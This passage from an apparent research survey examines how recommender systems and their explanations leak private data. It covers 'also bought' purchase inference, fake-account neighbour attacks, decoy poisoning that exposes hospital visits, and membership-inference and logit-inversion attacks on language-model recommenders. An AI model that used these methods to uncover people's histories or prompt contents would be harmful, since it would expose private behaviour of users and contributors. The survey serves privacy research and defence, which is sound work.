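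In the attack by Xin and colleagues, the attacker sees ten items shown to a person, without knowing which ones the person clicked, and tries to identify the five clicks that came just before. A neural network combines the vectors of the ten items into a summary and uses it to predict the clicks. The best versions start with the latest click and work backwards. To train the network, the attacker needs examples of what a service showed other people and what they had clicked before. Xin and colleagues trained it on 80% of users and tested it on a separate 10%.

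The experiments used data from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and MIND, a collection of news-reading logs. The best recall, the share of real clicks that appear among the attacker's guesses, was 23.6% on Zhihu and 87.7% on MIND. The paper labels these figures "Recall@10", but the attacker makes ten guesses for each of the five clicks, or 50 in all. On Zhihu, those 50 guesses included an average of 1.2 of the five real clicks. With 25 guesses, the best recall was 14.5% on Zhihu and 58.6% on MIND.

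These results are far better than random guessing in catalogues of 64,573 answers and 34,376 news articles. But the study doesn't compare the attack with guessing the most-clicked items. News readers often click on the same few stories, so that method might do quite well on MIND. Without the comparison, we can't tell how much the attacker learned from the ten items.

The most likely attacker probably works for the company or with it. Xin and colleagues observe that companies usually guard records of what users clicked but may share records of what the system showed more widely, for instance between departments. A stranger with a screenshot has the ten items but would still need training examples from a similar service, some of which might come from public datasets. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a related attack on recommenders built on language models,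 but the attacker needs the model's output scores.

### What an explanation adds

None of these attacks uses explanations. An onlooker who can read a "because you watched X" line doesn't need item vectors, a shadow recommender or other people's data. On Zhihu, the attacker made 50 guesses to find about one click and couldn't tell which guess was right. An item-based explanation drawn from the person's real history shows the onlooker one past interaction without any guessing.

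Some explanations reveal several interactions at once. An example in Zhang and Chen's survey shows films that the user rated four or five stars. An onlooker would learn that the user had seen those films and liked them.

An onlooker might see such explanations in three situations. The risks described here follow from what the explanations display, not from experiments:

- **Shared accounts.** Members of a household may see reasons based on one another's viewing. If they can also open the account's full history, the explanation adds no information in the strict sense, but it puts an item in front of someone who might never have gone looking for it. It may also mislead them, because "you" could be anybody who uses the account.
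- **Screenshots.** Someone who posts a picture of a strange recommendation may not notice that the line above it names a past purchase. The picture also outlasts any later change to their history, so deleting the purchase from the account doesn't help.
- **Leaked or shared records.** If a company stores explanations next to the items it showed, its records of what the system displayed also contain pieces of users' histories. A department that was never supposed to see customers' clicks could then read some of them directly, without Xin and colleagues' attack.

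Over time, an onlooker could piece together part of a person's history from many such lines. The membership attacks need this kind of data, but the sample would be biased. Services tend to name past items that resemble the recommendation, so the collected history would resemble the list of recommendations more than the full history does. Both the empty-account test and the hybrid attack would then be more likely to classify the person as a member.

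The onlooker may not need those attacks. In the experiments where only members got personal recommendations, a single truthful explanation such as "because you watched X" would reveal that the recipient was a member.

### In the history or in the training data?

An item-based explanation shows that the service had a record of the cited interaction when it produced the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, it also shows that the recommendation depended on that record. Neither fact establishes that the interaction was in the model's training data.

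Suppose a service trains its recommender on Sunday on everything its customers have watched. On Monday a customer watches a documentary. On Tuesday the service feeds the customer's updated history into Sunday's model and shows a row of recommendations whose title names the documentary. The title is accurate, even though the model was not trained on that viewing.

If the customer deletes an old film from their history, the service may stop naming it at once but keep using a model trained on it. So a film's absence from the explanations also doesn't prove that it wasn't in the training data.

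The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to keep a purchase secret, because the onlooker has learned about the purchase either way. It does matter to someone checking what a company did with their data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users could run membership attacks themselves to find out whether a recommender was trained on their data. Users can't learn this from a "because you watched" line, since a company could show one to a customer whose data it had kept out of training.

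### Could richer explanations reveal training data?

The variance and counterfactual-distance attacks on classifiers suggest two possible signals in recommender explanations. One is how much the attributions are concentrated on one past item rather than spread across many. The other is how many past items a counterfactual explanation has to remove. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of either signal, and He and colleagues' classification of membership attacks on recommenders has no category for attacks that use explanations.

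Both face a basic obstacle. Many recommenders, including EASE and most sequential models, calculate a list from the user's history alone and store nothing about the individual user. If two people have the same history, such a model gives them the same list, attributions and counterfactuals, even if it trained on only one of them. No attack can use those outputs to determine which of the two was in the training data. At best, it could determine that the data included somebody with a similar history, which identifies a person only if the history is very unusual.

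Attributions are therefore most likely to reveal whether someone was in the training data when that person has an unusual history. Suppose only one customer in the training data bought both an obscure book of poems and a particular drill. If the recommender gives the book most of the credit for recommending the drill, it may have learned the connection from that customer. A concentrated attribution would then suggest that the customer was in the training data, whereas a small variance suggested this in Shokri and colleagues' attack on classifiers. An attacker would also have to account for the length of the history, because a long one spreads the credit over more items. An explanation that names one film without any numbers wouldn't provide this signal.

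The number of deletions needed to change a recommendation looks less promising. It might be higher for members if the recommender fits their histories more closely. But the smallest sets that Černý and colleagues found were so small that members and non-members could differ only slightly. The number also depends heavily on the explanation method, and a popular film may remain recommended after many deletions simply because the recommender shows it to nearly everybody.

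No experiment has yet measured how much more a recommender reveals about its training data when it explains its recommendations. One could do so by taking established users with real histories and training the recommender on a random half of them. The same algorithm would then use each user's full history to produce a list, so that an attacker couldn't identify users outside the training data by the popular items that newcomers receive. One attacker would see only the lists and histories, while another would also see the attributions or counterfactuals. Any advantage the second attacker had in identifying who was in the training data would measure the additional leakage from explanations.

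## What can explanations reveal about other users?

Well over a decade before the attacks on classifier explanations, Ramakrishnan, Keller and colleagues (2001) warned in *Privacy Risks in Recommender Systems* that explanations could help an attacker discover connections between people, especially if they include the number of people a recommendation is based on. Those people may never see the explanation that exposes them. Later researchers inferred individual purchases from public "also bought" lists, and others used explanations to find private connections in graphs. But nobody seems to have tested how much the explanations shown to one recommender user reveal about another.

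### The customer who links two subjects

Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a customer, Abby, who has rated only networking books but gets a recommendation from the shop for *Evolution of Indian Classical Music*. A nearest-neighbour recommender would recommend it only if somebody with similar ratings of networking books had also rated the music book. So Abby can infer from the recommendation alone that at least one such person exists.

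She can find out more by opening a fake account and rating networking books one at a time until the system recommends the music book. This gives her the smallest set of ratings that triggers the recommendation, and so a good idea of what the other person has rated. The fake account never rates a music book, so it doesn't add a new link between the two subjects or disturb the result.

Abby still doesn't know who the person is. But suppose she also consults for the shop and can query its customer database for statistics, though not for individual records. She counts the customers who bought both books and finds only one. She then asks for the average age of customers who bought both, and gets that customer's age. She could have run these queries without the recommender, but she would have had no reason to try that combination of books. An explanation such as "one reader of your networking books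 also liked this" would have given her the count as well.

Abby can still learn about one person even if the system refuses to answer questions about small groups. Suppose 40 customers bought the networking book and 39 of them didn't buy the music book. Abby can ask for the sum of the ages in each group and subtract one from the other. Both groups are large, but the difference is the age of the one customer who bought both books. Explanations with exact counts could allow the same kind of subtraction if they describe overlapping groups.

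An explanation may also show the attacker how the recommender works. *When being Weak is Brave*, an earlier paper on the same idea, notes that an explanation can reveal that the system uses a nearest-neighbour algorithm. Abby needs to know this to interpret the results from her fake account.

### Why unusual tastes are risky

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call people who connect otherwise separate subjects "straddlers". If hundreds of customers read both networking and Indian music books, a recommendation from one subject to the other reveals little about any of them. The first customer to connect the two is the most exposed, and becomes safer as others do the same. A customer can also become a straddler without doing anything, for example when a company merges its records with another shop's.

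Ramakrishnan and colleagues linked two people whenever they had rated at least w of the same items. In a MovieLens dataset with 943 people and 1,682 films, chains of these links could connect any person to any film for every w up to 17. The researchers considered the privacy risk in this dataset negligible because so many people had rated the same popular films.

They then made an artificial dataset with three separate groups, each with 200 people and 75 items, and added three straddlers who had rated items in all the groups. As w increased, fewer of the straddlers had enough ratings in common with other people to connect the groups. At w = 8 only one straddler still connected them, and the estimated risk was highest. At w = 9 the groups separated and the risk fell to zero, but the system could no longer recommend items from one group to people in another.

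Requiring more evidence before linking people can increase a recommender's privacy risk before reducing it. The exact numbers matter less than this pattern, because the researchers designed the data to contain a few straddlers. They measured risk by how chain lengths changed with w, and didn't try to identify anyone.

### Finding a purchase in a changing list

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that an attacker could infer a customer's specific purchases from public lists of related items. The attacker must already know some of the customer's past purchases, which people often reveal in product reviews, social media posts or profiles on other sites. The attacker doesn't need a fake account or access to the customer database.

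The basic attack works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a list of items that the target is known to have.
2. The attacker regularly saves the "also bought" list for each of those items.
3. After each update, the attacker looks for other items that have appeared on these lists or moved up them.
4. If the same new item has risen on enough of the lists at once, the attacker infers that the target has just bought it.

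Suppose a woman has publicly reviewed a beekeeping manual, a Portuguese cookbook and a history of chess. One morning, a guide to divorce law appears on the "also bought" lists of all three. Any customer could have caused one of those changes, but very few people own all three books, so the woman probably bought the guide.

A single purchase can be enough to move an item because many related-items lists rank items by cosine similarity. When the system records only whether each customer has an item, the similarity of items a and t is

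similarity = n_at / √(n_a × n_t)

where n_a and n_t are the numbers of customers who have each item, and n_at is the number who have both. Take two obscure books with 20 and 30 buyers, two of whom bought both. If another owner of the first book buys the second, their similarity rises from 0.082 to 0.120, an increase of 48%. For two bestsellers with 20,000 and 30,000 buyers and 2,000 in common, one more such purchase raises the similarity by only 0.05%.

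Calandrino and colleagues therefore gave more weight to lists for obscure items and to sets of known items from different genres. A new item that rises on the lists for two seasons of the same television series provides little more evidence than one that rises on a single list, because mostly the same people watch both seasons.

### How well did the attack work?

The researchers tested the attack for four months on three very active users of LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books. The attacker knew 200 books from each user's collection. With one setting, the attack made 58 inferences per user and half were correct. With a stricter setting, it made six per user and 90% were correct. These users had been adding 30 to 40 books a month, so the stricter setting probably found only about 4% of their new books. Many of the mistakes happened because public libraries also had accounts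 on the site. A library might own all the books the attacker knew, so its new books could look like the target's.

A larger test used film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve Netflix's recommendations. Calandrino and colleagues built their own item-to-item recommender and ran it on random samples of 10,000 users. They assumed that every user made half of their ratings public, and attacked the roughly 1,570 users in each sample who had at least 100 public ratings. The attack found 4.5% of the films these users rated in one month (about 68 out of 1,510) at 90% accuracy, and 7.5% at 80% accuracy.

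This simulated attacker had some advantages. The recommender published 50 related films for each film, with exact similarity scores, and updated them every day. The attacker also knew how many films each user had rated in total. If the data had included all 460,000 users, the attack would have been much harder, because dozens of people would have rated most pairs of films on the same day.

The attack still did more than predict people's tastes. When a standard predictor ranked all the films for each user, more than half of the films the attack had found fell below the top 1,000.

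Calandrino and colleagues compared inference with prediction more directly on Hunch, a recommendation site that asked its users personal questions. Hunch published a measure of how often each pair of answers occurred together. For each of eight simulated users, the attacker knew 30 answers and tried to infer ten more, all to questions with at least four options. The attack got 59 of the 80 answers right (73.75%). A predictor that used the same published statistics, but not their changes over time, got 27 right (33.75%).

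That is strong evidence that changes in published statistics reveal more than the statistics do at any one time. But Hunch gave the attacker far more information than a shop's "also bought" box does, and the simulated users answered all their questions at about the same time, which made the changes easier to recognise. In a smaller test with five real volunteers, the attack could infer about a third of the hidden answers without making a mistake.

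The evidence from Amazon is weaker because the researchers couldn't see anyone's purchases. They monitored the related-items lists for products that several hundred active reviewers had written about. In one case, a film with a gay theme appeared on the lists for five products that the same man had reviewed, and its sales rank jumped at about the same time. The researchers inferred that he had bought it, and within a month he reviewed it. He was evidently happy to make this purchase public, but the same method could have revealed one he wanted to hide. In a month, the researchers made 290,182 inferences about Amazon customers, only 787 of which had support from at least five lists. It is not known what share of the inferences was correct, either overall or among those 787.

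### Is an "also bought" list an explanation?

The heading of an "also bought" list serves as an explanation, but the attack doesn't depend on it. If the shop changed the heading to "you may also like" and left the items in the same order, the attack would work just as well. At most, an attacker learns from the heading that the list depends on purchases and not only on product descriptions. A list based only on descriptions would reveal nothing about other customers. So the 2011 results are better evidence about the risk of publishing recommendations than about how much more explanations leak.

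Personal explanations could help with the same attack, though no one appears to have tried it. An attacker could create a fake account whose history contains 50 items that the target is known to have. A plain list of recommendations doesn't show which of the 50 led to each one, but an explanation such as "because you bought the beekeeping manual" does. The attacker could save these explanations every day and use them to rebuild parts of many related-items lists from one account, even if the shop had removed those lists from its public pages.

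It's hard to say how well the original attack would work now. Publishing lists of similar items was still standard practice in 2020, according to Hidano, Murakami and colleagues in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*. But the attack also depends on how long the lists are, how often they change and how many customers influence them, so a test on today's large shops could give very different results. Calandrino and colleagues found that the attack worked better on smaller or newer sites than on large, established ones, so a specialist bookshop may expose its customers more than Amazon does, even with the same software.

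### Surrounding someone with fake neighbours

User-based recommenders allow a more direct attack, which Calandrino and colleagues describe but didn't test. Suppose the system recommends whatever a user's k nearest neighbours have bought, and the attacker knows about eight of the target's purchases. The attacker opens k fake accounts and puts those items in each account's purchase history.

The k nearest neighbours of each fake account are then very likely to be the other k − 1 fake accounts and the target. The fake accounts have bought only the eight known items, so any other item the system recommends must come from the target's history. Eight items should be enough to single out an average person among hundreds of thousands of users. The attacker also has to know k and how the system measures similarity.

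Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private User-based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Based on K-means Clustering*, give a small example with ratings. The target has rated three items 3, 5 and 4, and the attacker copies those ratings into a fake account. When the target rates something new, the recommendations to the fake account are likely to reveal what it was. If the attacker also learns how the similarity between the two accounts has changed, they may be able to work out the new rating. (Private nearest-neighbour methods try to prevent such attacks by choosing neighbours partly at random.)

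Some explanations would also show the attacker how the target rated an item. The early film study by Herlocker and colleagues included a chart of each neighbour's rating and similarity to the user. In the fake-account attack, the target is the only neighbour who could have rated the new film, so the chart would show whether they liked it, as well as what the recommendation already reveals, that they had seen it. This is only a deduction from how the attack works, but it's one of the clearest cases where an explanation would leak something the recommendation doesn't.

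### Finding older behaviour

An attacker who watches lists change learns only what people do after the watching starts. Hidano and colleagues developed an attack on matrix factorization that can also reveal earlier behaviour. The attacker uses fake ratings to link a sensitive item, such as a hospital, with harmless "decoy" items, such as a restaurant. After the recommender retrains, it recommends the decoys to people who have been to the hospital. If one of them shares these recommendations on social media, the attacker can infer the hospital visit.

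To design the fake ratings, the attacker tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ ‖v*_y − v_x‖² + Σ ‖v*_x − v_x‖² + µ‖V* − V‖²

Here v_x is the sensitive item's vector before the attack, and v*_x and v*_y are the vectors of the sensitive item and a decoy after it. V and V* contain the vectors of all the items before and after the attack. The first term moves the decoys towards the sensitive item's original position, and the second keeps the sensitive item where it was. The third limits changes to the whole catalogue, so that the fake accounts look less suspicious. The attacker chooses µ, the weight on this third term.

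One test used visits to 1,983 places in Manhattan by 1,722 Foursquare users, 18 of whom had visited a particular hospital. The attacker added 86 fake accounts and chose a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line as decoys. When the attacker accused only people who had received all three decoys, every accusation was correct, and the attack found half of the hospital's visitors. On MovieLens, the researchers tried to find the 20 people, out of 814, who had given five stars to a film about adultery. With 41 fake accounts, 74.6% of the accusations were correct, and the attack found 23.5% of those people. Random accusations would have been right about 1% of the time on Foursquare and 2.5% on MovieLens.

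The fake accounts in these attacks were not disguised, and a detector trained on real users' ratings caught all of them. With µ set to 10 on the Foursquare data, the detector caught about 42%. At that setting, 70.8% of the accusations were correct, and the attack found 23.3% of the visitors, or about four people. So an attacker can avoid some detection, but the attack becomes considerably less effective.

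The attacker must also see part of the target's recommendation list. The attack is therefore on a recipient, but the attacker can carry it out from other accounts without seeing the recipient's history.

Hidano and colleagues didn't use explanations, and a faithful explanation might protect the target. If the restaurant came with the line "because you visited this hospital", the target would see the connection and be less likely to share the recommendation. But if they shared it with the line included, anyone who saw it could read about the visit without needing the attack.

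### Explanations that reveal private links

The most direct experiments on explanations and private connections use graph neural networks that classify the points of a graph rather than recommend anything. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (Olatunji et al., 2022) studies an attacker who sees which features mattered for each point and wants to know which points are linked. In Cora, one of the paper's datasets, the points are research papers, the features are words from their abstracts, and the links are citations.

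Their simplest attack predicts that two points are linked if their explanations are similar. This works because a graph neural network tends to treat linked points alike. The table shows the AUC for this attack and for the same attack using the points' features instead of the explanations.

| Dataset | Features, no explanations | Gradient | Zorro | GNNExplainer | GraphLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
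| Cora | 0.799 | 0.984 | 0.871 | 0.537 | 0.505 |
| CoraML | 0.706 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.484 | 0.520 |
| Bitcoin | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.427 | 0.551 | 0.504 |

Gradient explanations revealed the most, although they described the model's decisions poorly and so would have been of little use to users. GNNExplainer and GraphLIME were much safer against this attack, but for reasons that also limit their usefulness. GNNExplainer rated almost all features as equally important, and GraphLIME picked out too few features to describe the decision well. Zorro's explanations were the most faithful overall and leaked a lot on the two citation datasets.

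An attacker who already has the features can combine them with the explanations. On Cora, the strongest version of this attack reached an AUC of 0.949, while the method it builds on, which uses features and labels but no explanations, reached 0.736. The difference is a reasonable estimate of how much additional information the explanations leak. However, the tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In all of Cora, only about one pair of papers in 675 is linked, so even an attack with an AUC of 0.984 could produce many false links.

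*ReconXF* (Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra, 2025) tests whether adding noise to the features and labels would prevent the attack. In its scenario, a social network gives researchers noisy data about its users, along with accurate explanations of its moderation decisions. With heavy noise on Cora, the AUC of the attack without explanations fell from 0.720 to 0.525, close to guessing. The ReconXF attack, which tries to correct for the noise, reached 0.944 with gradient explanations. A version that used only the explanations and noisy labels did slightly better, at 0.959.

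So protecting the data does little good if the service also publishes unprotected explanations. But on a much larger citation graph, with 169,343 papers, no version of the attack did noticeably better than guessing.

Olatunji and colleagues excluded explanations that return neighbouring points or links. They call reconstructing the private graph trivial in that case, because the explanation already contains part of it.

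### Paths through other people

Path explanations in a recommender come close to this trivial case. In a graph of users and items, a link between a user and an item is an entry in the interaction matrix. Suppose a shop recommends a lens and shows the path "you, camera, William, lens". Without having to infer anything, the shopper learns two entries from William's row, that he bought the camera and that he bought the lens.

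*Explainable Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs for Recommendation* (2018) gives a real example from MovieLens, in which the system explains why it would recommend *Shakespeare in Love* to user 4825. Two of the three paths in the explanation involve other users' behaviour, including that of users 940 and 5448. The user numbers are anonymous, and the paper also suggests wording that mentions only a shared actor or a similar film. But a service that displayed the full paths would disclose other people's viewing records.

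One such path reveals only a few links. To recover most of William's purchases, an attacker would need many recommendations whose paths included him, and could perhaps get them by changing a fake account's history. Shokri and colleagues recovered training records from a classifier's explanations in a similar way, choosing each query to reveal new records. No one seems to have published an experiment that tries this with a recommender's paths.

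Removing William's name helps, but may not be enough. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) describes an explanation that tells a shopper they got a recommendation because someone they follow bought a related product. Even without a name, a shopper who follows only a few people could often guess who it was. A path that shows several of an anonymous person's purchases gives more clues to their identity. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reports that a few interactions, combined with information about which items are similar, can help re-identify users.

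The service could leave out every path that involves another person, but Ghazimatin and colleagues object that the explanation would no longer give the true cause. Their method, PRINCE, explains a recommendation using only the recipient's own actions, such as "you bought these shoes and reviewed this camera". They argue that this avoids the privacy problem of paths.

An explanation that cites only the user's own ratings avoids showing another person's purchases, but Abby's example suggests that it may not remove the risk completely. If the shop told her "we recommend this music book because you rated these two networking books", it would still confirm that somebody had connected the two subjects. It would also show her the relevant networking books without her needing a fake account.

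### Hiding people in a crowd

A service can also merge the people along a path into a general statement. *Ekar* (2019), which describes another path-based recommender, explains a recommendation for *Raiders of the Lost Ark* with the rule "Users who like A also like B". This rule reveals almost nothing about any one person if a thousand people liked both films, but if only one person did, it reveals the same fact as the path, except for that person's name.

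The reader usually can't tell these two cases apart unless the service gives a number. Numbers make an explanation more informative, but they also let an attacker see when a statement describes a single person. Larger numbers can also be revealing if the attacker sees them change. For some pairs of books, LibraryThing published exactly how many members had both. If that number rises from three to four overnight, one more person has both books, and an attacker who knows some of the target's collection could check whether other pairs changed at the same time.

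Merging also works badly in small groups, such as a family choosing a film. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis, 2026) extends counterfactual explanations to groups. These explanations can name anything that any member has watched or bought. If two people share a recommendation and the explanation names a film that one of them has never seen, that person knows the other watched it.

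In a group of three, what an explanation reveals depends on who reads it. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the example of a trip chosen because two members prefer hiking and one prefers city tours. The member who prefers city tours learns what both of the others want. Each hiker learns that the other two disagree, but can't tell which of them prefers hiking. The paper recommends hiding sensitive preferences in such explanations, though it acknowledges that this can make the recommendation harder to understand.

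## What changes when a language model makes and explains the recommendation?

A language-model recommender reads people's histories as text and can write its reasons as text, so its explanations might repeat anything it has read, including another customer's purchases. Experiments show that attackers can learn what is in such a recommender's prompt from its recommendation lists or its internal scores. Nobody appears to have tested whether attackers can also learn this from the written explanations.

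### Whose data the model reads

In the simplest design, the service puts the recipient's history into the prompt (the text the model receives with each request) and asks the model to recommend the next film. This prompt contains nothing about other users.

Many designs include other users' data in the prompt. In few-shot or in-context recommendation, the prompt contains worked examples, each with one user's history and the items recommended to that user. *AdaptRec* (2025) selects users similar to the recipient and describes what each one watched and chose next. *LLMs as Better Recommenders with Natural Language Collaborative Signals* (2025) also retrieves similar users' histories, re-ranks them by how much they are likely to help, and adds them to the prompt in plain language.

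A company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own records. According to *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), models that write explanations are usually trained on customers' reviews, because reviewers tend to give reasons for their opinions. Other systems retrieve relevant reviews when they need them and use them to write the explanation. One example is REXHA, which Sun, Chen and colleagues present in *Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation* (2025).

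| Where the data is | Recipient's data | Contributors' data |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the current user in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Not usually | Yes |
| Retrieved histories or reviews | Possibly | Yes |
| Fine-tuning data | Often | Yes |
| The model's original training text | Only if it was in the text collected | Only if it was in the text collected |

A prompt holds only a few people's records, but the model can copy them word for word. Fine-tuning data may cover every customer, but the model memorizes only some of it.

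### Detecting someone in the prompt

When the prompt contains worked examples, an attacker can try to find out whether someone's record is in the prompt, as well as whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Learning Recommendation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first attacks of this kind. In these attacks, the attacker knows which language model the service uses, the target's history and the items recommended to the target. The attacker can send requests and read the answers, but can't see the prompt or the model's output probabilities.

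They tested four attacks:

- **Similarity.** The attacker submits the target's history and checks how closely the new recommendations resemble it. This adapts the older attacks on conventional recommenders, using the meaning of the titles instead of vectors learned from ratings.
- **Inquiry.** The attacker asks whether the model has seen a user with this history, and tells it to answer only yes or no.
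- **Memorization (ItemMem).** The attacker submits the target's history and counts how many of the ten new recommendations were also in the target's earlier list. If the model is copying a worked example, most of them will match. The best threshold was usually between six and ten matches.
- **Poisoning (RecInertia).** The attacker replaces some items in the history with very different ones. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably repeating an example it has seen. Despite the name, this attack adds nothing to the training data.

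He et al. ran these attacks on six open models: Llama 3, Llama 4, Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. They used data on MovieLens films, Amazon books and Amazon beauty products, and a conventional graph recommender supplied the lists in the worked examples. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the six models. F1 combines the share of users flagged as members who are members with the share of all members identified.

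| Attack | Films | Books | Beauty products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.11–0.67 | 0.25–0.67 | 0.39–0.67 |
| Inquiry | 0.74–0.96 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Memorization | 0.94–1.00 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Poisoning | 0.65–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.55–0.90 |

These scores look better than they are, because the tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. An attacker who called everybody a member would score 0.67, so the similarity attack was useless. The memorization attack on films guessed correctly at least 91% of the time for every model. The poisoning results are harder to trust because two of the reported figures conflict. He and colleagues say that the poisoning attack's advantage over guessing peaked at about 45%, which would mean about 72% of guesses were correct, but an F1 score of 1.00 means the attack made no mistakes.

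The memorization attack worked about equally well with one, five or ten examples in the prompt, while the inquiry attack became less effective as the number grew. Some newer models also refuse to answer questions about what they have seen, which weakens the inquiry attack. These refusals don't stop the memorization attack, because it looks like an ordinary request for recommendations.

In a real attack, members would make up a much smaller share of the people tested. Suppose a service with 6,040 users, as in the MovieLens data, includes data from ten of them in its prompt. An attack that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members would flag about 60 of them and at most ten members. Most of the people flagged would therefore be non-members, unless the attacker already had some reason to suspect the target.

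A service that retrieves similar users as examples for the prompt might be easier to attack. As in the fake-neighbour attack on older recommenders, the attacker could copy the target's history into a fake account, and the service would then probably put the target's record into the prompt. The attacker could then test whether the service holds any record of the target, not just whether it happened to choose them as an example. He et al. didn't test this attack.

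The experiments also did not test explanations, since their requests for recommendations limited the model to a numbered list of titles. They therefore show that a list alone can reveal a worked example. For films, an explanation had little room to improve the best attack on these models. There was more room for beauty products, because the memorization attack on Llama 4 scored only 0.51.

With fine-tuned recommenders, attackers may again try to determine whether a record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a reference model through distillation, which uses one model's outputs to teach another. Their attack combines the reference model's confidence, error and internal vectors. It did significantly better than shadow-model attacks in tests with T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3, and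 it also didn't use explanations.

### Reconstructing the prompt from scores

An inversion attack tries to recover the target's history, which the membership attacks need in advance. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* tests one that uses logits, the scores a language model gives to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Even if the visible answer is just "Yes", the scores of all the other words also depend on the prompt.

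The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker builds 1.5 million artificial prompts from public ratings, sends prompts like these to the recommender and collects the logits.
2. A smaller language model learns to turn the logits back into the prompt.
3. Given the logits from a real user's request, this model proposes several possible prompts. The attacker submits each of them to the recommender and keeps the one whose logits are closest to the real ones.

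The researchers attacked two recommenders. TallRec is a fine-tuned language model that predicts whether a user will like an item, and CoLLM also uses vectors from a conventional recommender.

| Recommender and data | Titles recovered | Age and gender both correct |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| TallRec, books | 34.6% | 83.4% |
| CoLLM, films | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| CoLLM, books | 26.1% | 28.3% |

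The often-quoted figures of nearly 65% of items and 87% for age and gender are the best of the four results. They also depended on suitable training data. The artificial prompts covered 96% of the test titles for films and 83% for books, and a version of the attack trained on general instructions recovered almost no titles. Accuracy fell by 20–24% as the number of titles in the prompt rose from three to eleven, so a prompt with dozens of past purchases would probably be harder to reconstruct.

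The book results suggest that the attack extracts information from the prompt itself. When a dataset didn't record age and gender, the researchers filled them in at random. If the book test used these random values, as seems likely, the attacker couldn't have guessed them from the person's taste in books. Making the recommender worse did little to prevent the attack, which still recovered 62.5% of film titles after the researchers trained TallRec on corrupted data.

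Ordinary users don't see logits, so an attacker would have to intercept them between the language model and the recommendation service, or have an account that returns them. The attacker would also need to collect logits for a great many of their own prompts.

The researchers chose logits partly because attacks on the visible text work poorly when a recommender outputs only "Yes" or "No". That limitation may disappear if the service also explains its recommendations. A written explanation gives the attacker far more text that depends on the prompt, and the service shows it to anyone who receives a recommendation. But nobody seems to have tested the inversion attack on explanations, so we don't know how much of a prompt they would reveal.

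### What a good explanation gives away

An explanation can reveal the recipient's history without any inversion, because explanations often persuade by citing that history. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, compared two kinds of film explanation in an experiment with 759 Americans. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both kinds, in up to 100 words. The prompt for generic explanations named only the recommended film. The prompt for contextualized explanations also listed films the participant had seen and included an instruction to highlight how the recommendation appealed to that history.

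Participants found that the contextualized explanations met more of their needs, such as understanding and trusting the recommendation, and they were also more willing to watch the film. Mentioning more of their past films raised these ratings further, although too much detail could feel redundant.

The generic explanation couldn't reveal the participant's history, because the model had never received it. Giving the model that history made its explanations more useful, but they also disclosed every past film they named. Feng and colleagues didn't measure privacy concerns, and their participants mostly had little to hide, since the starting films came from a list of popular favourites. Someone whose recent purchases were about divorce or depression might rate the same level of detail quite differently.

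People may like explanations less when they draw on information about others. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier study of 341 people by Sun and colleagues, in which users trusted a fitness plan less when the explanation revealed that it relied on their friends' activities. Users gave privacy as one of their reasons. A company that followed both studies would tell recipients more about their own history and less about anyone else's, which would protect contributors if the model kept to this policy.

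### Could the reasons expose other people?

A "because you watched X" template has one blank, and the company's software controls what goes in it. A language model writing freely can use anything in its prompt. If the prompt describes a similar user who watched four films and then chose a fifth, the model might justify the fifth film by mentioning that person. This would be a user-based explanation that nobody at the company designed, and it could reveal several of that person's interactions, as a path explanation can.

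The model might equally invent the similar user. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that fluent explanations may be post-hoc, and that current tests mostly measure whether explanations sound plausible. An attacker who reads about "another viewer" would need a way to check that this person exists, such as already knowing part of their history.

Reviews are another possible source. In *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2022) gave an explanation-writing model access to retrieved reviews because earlier models often wrote generic or false statements. On data from Yelp, TripAdvisor and Amazon, the new explanations followed more reliably from real reviews. This makes the explanations more accurate, but it also keeps them closer to reviewers' words. The privacy harm is usually small when a review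 is public, but it could be greater if the reviewer has deleted it or if the company also trains on private feedback.

Models fine-tuned on reviews may reproduce some of them, although probably not the most unusual ones. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) cites evidence that language models are more likely to memorize text that appears repeatedly, and that removing duplicates reduces memorization and privacy risks. A stock phrase from a thousand reviews is therefore more likely to reappear than one customer's remark about an illness. Retrieval doesn't protect rare remarks in this way, because it can put a single relevant review directly into the prompt.

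The closest evidence comes from general-purpose language models. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a finding by Green and colleagues that a model's reasoning traces (the working it writes before its answer) can leak sensitive information even when the answer appears to preserve privacy. By analogy, a service that displayed its recommender's reasoning as the explanation could expose details that the list of recommendations leaves out. An explanation written for customers may leak less, because it is usually shorter and more polished than a reasoning trace.

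By late 2026, no published experiment appeared to have tested whether the explanations a recommender generates reveal the contents of its prompt, memorized reviews or other users' histories. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, which reviews more than 200 studies, lists memorization, membership inference and leakage from long prompts among the privacy risks, but its discussion of them includes no test of explanations.

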